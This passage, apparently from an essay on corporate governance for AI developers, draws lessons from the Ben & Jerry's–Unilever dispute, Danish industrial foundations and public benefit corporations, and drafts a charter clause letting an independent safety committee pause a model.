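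Five days later, the company announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the company had added the directors improperly and its owners were undermining the mission's independence. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

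Magnum changed the board without using the removal clause. A court may still find the eligibility rules unlawful, but the directors who opposed the owner have already lost their seats.

Unilever had its own reasons to object to the board. Investors sued Unilever and several of its officers over what they had said, or failed to say, about the West Bank resolution. A judge dismissed the suit, but Unilever had to defend a decision it hadn't wanted. Fried and Reiter call the danger that the people protecting a mission may do too much "Ben & Jerry's risk."

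### Who should hold the power

| Holder | What speaks for it | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | They know the company and have staked their reputations on the mission | Their wealth depends on its stock, and nobody can remove them if they change their minds |
| Trustees without stock | They gain nothing from a risky release | They depend on the company for information and may become careless |
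| A charity | It has a lasting purpose that an attorney general can enforce | If it owns stock, it may put growth first |
| Employees | They see problems early and are hard to replace | They may side with their managers or protect their stock |
| The state | It answers to voters and can enforce its decisions | It may want the model for its own purposes, and its policy can change after an election |

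A state that holds a special share could stop a reckless founder. But the same share could have helped the government remove limits on a model, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The power to stop a model seems better held by a charity or by trustees who own no stock, provided that they don't rely on executives to tell them when to use it.

### What companies owned by foundations show

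Charities have controlled large companies in northern Europe for generations. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) explains that such a foundation has no owners or members, and that its founder can't take back what they donated. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* lists Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk among the companies these foundations control.

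*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with roughly 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |

More equity means less debt, which helps a company get through a bad year. The difference in equity remained after the researchers accounted for size, industry and profitability, though it was smaller when they compared foundation-owned companies with family firms. Foundation-owned companies also closed or merged less often than others, but not significantly less often than family firms. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a patient owner of any kind.

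Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that the 40-year figures have a selection problem. Founders usually donate existing companies that have done well enough to be worth preserving. Suppose 20% of all companies reach age 25, and half of those reach 40. If founders donate only 25-year-old companies and foundation ownership has no effect, half of the donated companies will still reach 40, compared with 10% of all companies.

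In *Industrial foundations live forever*, a popular summary from Copenhagen Business School, Thomsen said that industrial foundations live "five times longer" than other types of companies. This claim goes further than the paper and doesn't follow from the survival figures above. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research. These funders had an interest in the results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

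The study measured survival and caution, not whether foundation ownership raises profits. Earlier research generally found that foundation-owned companies did about as well as others on profits and share returns. The 2018 study also gives some evidence against the worry that foundations protect bad managers. Foundation-owned companies normally had fewer managers leave than others of similar size, but the number leaving rose more sharply after the company made a loss.

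The main difficulty for an AI developer is that a typical industrial foundation exists to preserve its company. Such foundations' record is good evidence that an owner without a personal profit motive can be stable for decades, but much weaker evidence that such an owner would stop a profitable product for the public's sake. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that foundations' reluctance to dilute their ownership may limit their access to outside capital. This would seriously handicap a frontier developer, though a foundation could reduce the problem by holding shares with extra votes.

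### What listed public benefit corporations show

A developer could rely on its status as a public benefit corporation, without a special holder. The few other listed companies that have tried this are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Boston 25 News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

Veeva is the most useful case because it went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, after its stockholders voted for the change. The vote shows that investors don't always reject the form. It is weaker evidence about outside investors, because Veeva's founder and other early holders had shares with ten votes each. Approving the change also didn't require investors to give up any particular product or sale at the time.

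These companies show that a public benefit corporation can trade on a stock exchange without trouble, but not that its directors will make an expensive sacrifice. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". A frontier developer that relied on this legal form alone would have no outside guardian to press its directors when that happened.

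### What the power covers and who replaces the holders

The right to elect directors covers every subject, including dangers that the drafters didn't foresee, but it is slow because the guardians have to persuade or replace directors first. A veto over named decisions works faster, but someone may find a way around the list, as Unilever did by selling the Israeli business itself. A drafter can prevent this by defining the veto by its result. For example, "no one may transfer the weights without consent" covers a parent company, a subsidiary and a future owner, while "the chief executive may not sell the weights" doesn't.

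A veto over changes to the company's purpose is the easiest power for investors to accept, because it rarely affects business. But it protects only the wording of that purpose. The charter attached to the Ben & Jerry's agreement included a long mission statement, and the dispute was over who could apply it. If a drafter can obtain only one power, the best choice is usually the right to elect most of the directors, since they can dismiss the chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's board was responsible for the mission, but Unilever chose the chief executive.

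Guardians who choose their own successors are hard for investors to capture, but they may keep choosing people who think alike, until nobody notices a mistake. If the company chooses their successors, the guardians may become advisers who never object. A reasonable compromise is to let the guardians choose from candidates nominated by several outside institutions, and to give members staggered fixed terms. The charter should set the terms and qualifications, and any change to them should apply only to future members. Under that rule, the nine-year limit at Ben & Jerry's would have taken years to affect anyone.

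Filling a board seat shouldn't require the company's cooperation. Under the Ben & Jerry's agreement, the independent directors nominated their successors, but Unilever still had to elect them. A special share that lets the guardians elect directors themselves removes that step.

### Information, staff and pay

Executives can weaken a guardian without changing its formal powers by keeping it uninformed. The Ben & Jerry's directors allege that a Unilever executive told their chief executive to "limit the board's access to management". An AI developer's guardians need the right to question any employee privately and to see test results before executives summarize them. They also need a few technical staff they can hire and dismiss themselves, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee isn't known to have. More access makes leaks more likely and can slow the company down, so the drafter should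 add strict confidentiality duties and a deadline for each review.

A company that sets the guardians' budget every year can punish them for a decision it dislikes. The Ben & Jerry's agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, after which they could stop if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding it, and that Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

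An endowment, a fund that the company pays for once, is safer. Guardians who spend $10 million a year on staff and testing would need an endowment of $250 million, at a spending rate of 4% a year. That is a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The fund should hold a broad mix of investments, because guardians whose budget depends on the developer's stock lose money when they order a pause. An endowment can also support guardians who do little work, so guardians should publish their accounts and the number of reviews they complete.

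### Who can sue

Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the merger that two Ben & Jerry's directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The April text of the agreement gave two named people a narrower right. Acting together, they could enforce terms on matters such as employee benefits, jobs, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded businesses. Their right didn't cover the clauses on the social mission and the brand.

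Ben & Jerry's was a party to the agreement, but Unilever owned it, so the court had to decide whether the independent directors could sue in the company's name. Judge Castel ruled that their powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He recognized that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board.

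A drafter can avoid this result by giving the guardians an explicit right to sue in their own names over every power they hold. Former guardians should be able to challenge their own removal, since otherwise a company could end a lawsuit by dismissing the plaintiffs. An attorney general is a useful second enforcer who doesn't depend on the company for a seat or a salary, but may have other priorities. Too many potential plaintiffs could tie up every release in court, so giving the right only to the guardians and one public official is probably enough.

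### The vote that removes the lock, and when it ends

A mission lock strong enough to resist investors also makes it hard to correct the trustees who enforce it. They might stop a safe model because they misunderstood a test, or a government or rival might gain influence over them. If nobody can overrule the trustees, the company can only try to persuade them or sue.

A supermajority override of the kind Anthropic adopted lets stockholders abolish the guardians if something has clearly gone wrong. At a threshold of 85%, nearly all the owners must agree, so a few impatient funds can't do it alone. The override may also persuade investors to accept a stronger lock.

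The case against an override is that stockholders are most likely to agree to use it when the guardians are costing them money, which may be when the guardians are doing their job. Even an unused override could lead the guardians to avoid a justified pause to keep their position. Large investors can also coordinate far more easily than the people a model might harm.

Whether a threshold counts all outstanding votes or only votes cast matters as much as the percentage. If holders of 20% of the votes never take part, a threshold of 85% of outstanding votes is impossible to reach, but holders of 68% of all votes can meet a threshold of 85% of votes cast. A drafter who wants a usable override should count only votes cast and raise the percentage if necessary.

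The best compromise is probably to let stockholders replace the guardians but not abolish the guardians' power. Replacing them could require 85% of the votes cast at two meetings six months apart, a written reason, and replacements from the same outside list. Stockholders could then remove captured guardians, but they couldn't choose the successors or remove the guardians during a short pause. The outside institutions could still make poor nominations, but that is a smaller danger than having no guardians.

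A lock can end on a set date, after an event such as the founders' departure, or never. A fixed date helps if the lock turns out to be a mistake, but opponents can wait until it passes. Danish foundations can't ordinarily dissolve while their purpose remains valid. Opponents therefore gain nothing by waiting, but a rule that no longer makes sense may last for generations. For a power over AI models, a public review every ten years is better than automatic expiry. The lock would continue unless the guardians and a supermajority of stockholders both voted to end it.

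### A draft power to pause

The following clause applies these choices to an invented developer whose independent trust appoints a Safety Committee. It belongs in the charter, which can give some of the board's powers to other people.

1. **Trigger.** The committee may order a pause in a model's training, release or operation if it finds in writing that continuing creates a serious risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and that no lesser measure would reduce the risk enough in time.
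2. **Who may use it.** The committee has five members, who may not work for the company or own its stock. Three of them may order a pause. Any one member may order a hold of up to 72 hours, once per model in any six months.
3. **Length.** A pause ends after 45 days unless three members renew it for another 45. After 180 days, each renewal needs four votes.
4. **Review.** An outside reviewer, whom the board and the committee choose together each January, gets full access to the evidence and reports to both within 30 days. The board may end a pause early if the reviewer finds no valid trigger and two-thirds of the directors agree.
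5. **Licensees.** The company may not give anyone a copy of a model's weights unless the recipient agrees to stop using the model within 24 hours of a pause order. It may not publish weights without the committee's consent.
6. **Protection.** During a pause, nobody may change the committee's membership, qualifications or budget, except to fill a vacancy. Members may sue in their own names at the company's expense, and so may former members over their removal.

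The numbers in the trigger resemble California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. They exclude a model that is merely rude or politically biased, which makes the power easier to defend in court. The clause would miss harms that build up slowly, such as a chatbot that makes many lonely users more isolated, so ordinary managers and directors would still have to handle those.

Under the third term, a pause ends if the committee does nothing. This is a risk if the members are slow, but it stops them from blocking a product indefinitely by refusing to meet. The first period, slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, gives the reviewer time to report before the first renewal.

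The fifth term requires the company to settle its partners' duties before they receive a model. A partner such as Microsoft might demand a lower price in return. Nobody can recall published weights, so the committee has to act before publication. Seger and colleagues recommend alternatives to publishing weights, such as staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Staged release would give the committee more chances to stop the release.

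### A hostile bid, a mass resignation and a government order

Suppose a rival offers a high price for the developer while the committee is pausing its best model. Buying ordinary shares wouldn't give the rival a seat on the committee, but if the board also agreed, the rival could merge the developer into a company whose charter lacks the clause. Delaware courts don't automatically treat a merger like a charter amendment when deciding whether a class of shares gets a separate vote. The draft therefore needs a seventh term requiring the trust's consent to remove or weaken the clause "by amendment, merger, conversion, sale of the weights or otherwise". The directors could still sell the company to a buyer that kept the clause.

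The committee could also misuse its power by inventing a danger to drive the bidder away. The written finding and the outside review make this harder. If the reviewer found no valid trigger, two-thirds of the directors could end the pause.

Suppose 700 of the developer's 1,000 employees threaten to leave unless the committee lifts the pause. OpenAI's board faced a similar threat in 2023 and gave in. This committee has a somewhat better chance of holding out, because it has dismissed nobody, the first pause period is short, and staff can judge its written reasons. Within a day or two, it should publish as much of the finding as security allows.

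Maintaining a pause also takes fewer people than running a business. If all 700 left, the remaining staff could probably keep the model switched off, although they might struggle to protect its weights from thieves. The licence term would stop a partner from running the paused model for the departing staff, but it couldn't stop those staff from building another one. The clause can preserve the pause, but doing so might destroy the company, and the committee would have to consider whether a less careful rival would then take its place.

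Committee members could also resign, and if three of the five left, the other two wouldn't have enough votes to renew the pause. The draft should let the remaining members extend it once, for 45 days, while the trust fills the empty seats. If all five resigned, the trust would have to appoint replacements before the current period ended.

Government orders are the hardest case for the clause. If the European Commission orders a model off the market, the company doesn't need the committee's consent to comply, because the clause doesn't force it to keep supplying the model. A valid American order to supply a paused model would override the clause, just as it would override a mission clause. The draft can still require executives to tell the committee about the order within 24 hours, unless the law forbids it, and to supply only what the order covers. The committee should also be able to make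 the company ask a court to review a doubtful order.

Military customers pose another problem because they may run a model on systems the developer can't reach. The Pentagon would probably refuse a licence that let an outside committee switch off its software during an operation, and might exclude a supplier that demanded one. The drafter could exempt government copies, but the pause would then not cover some of the most dangerous uses. Alternatively, the drafter could keep the fifth term as it is and accept that the company may lose the contract. A company that chooses the exemption should have the committee approve each model before the military receives it, since that may be the committee's last chance to stop it.
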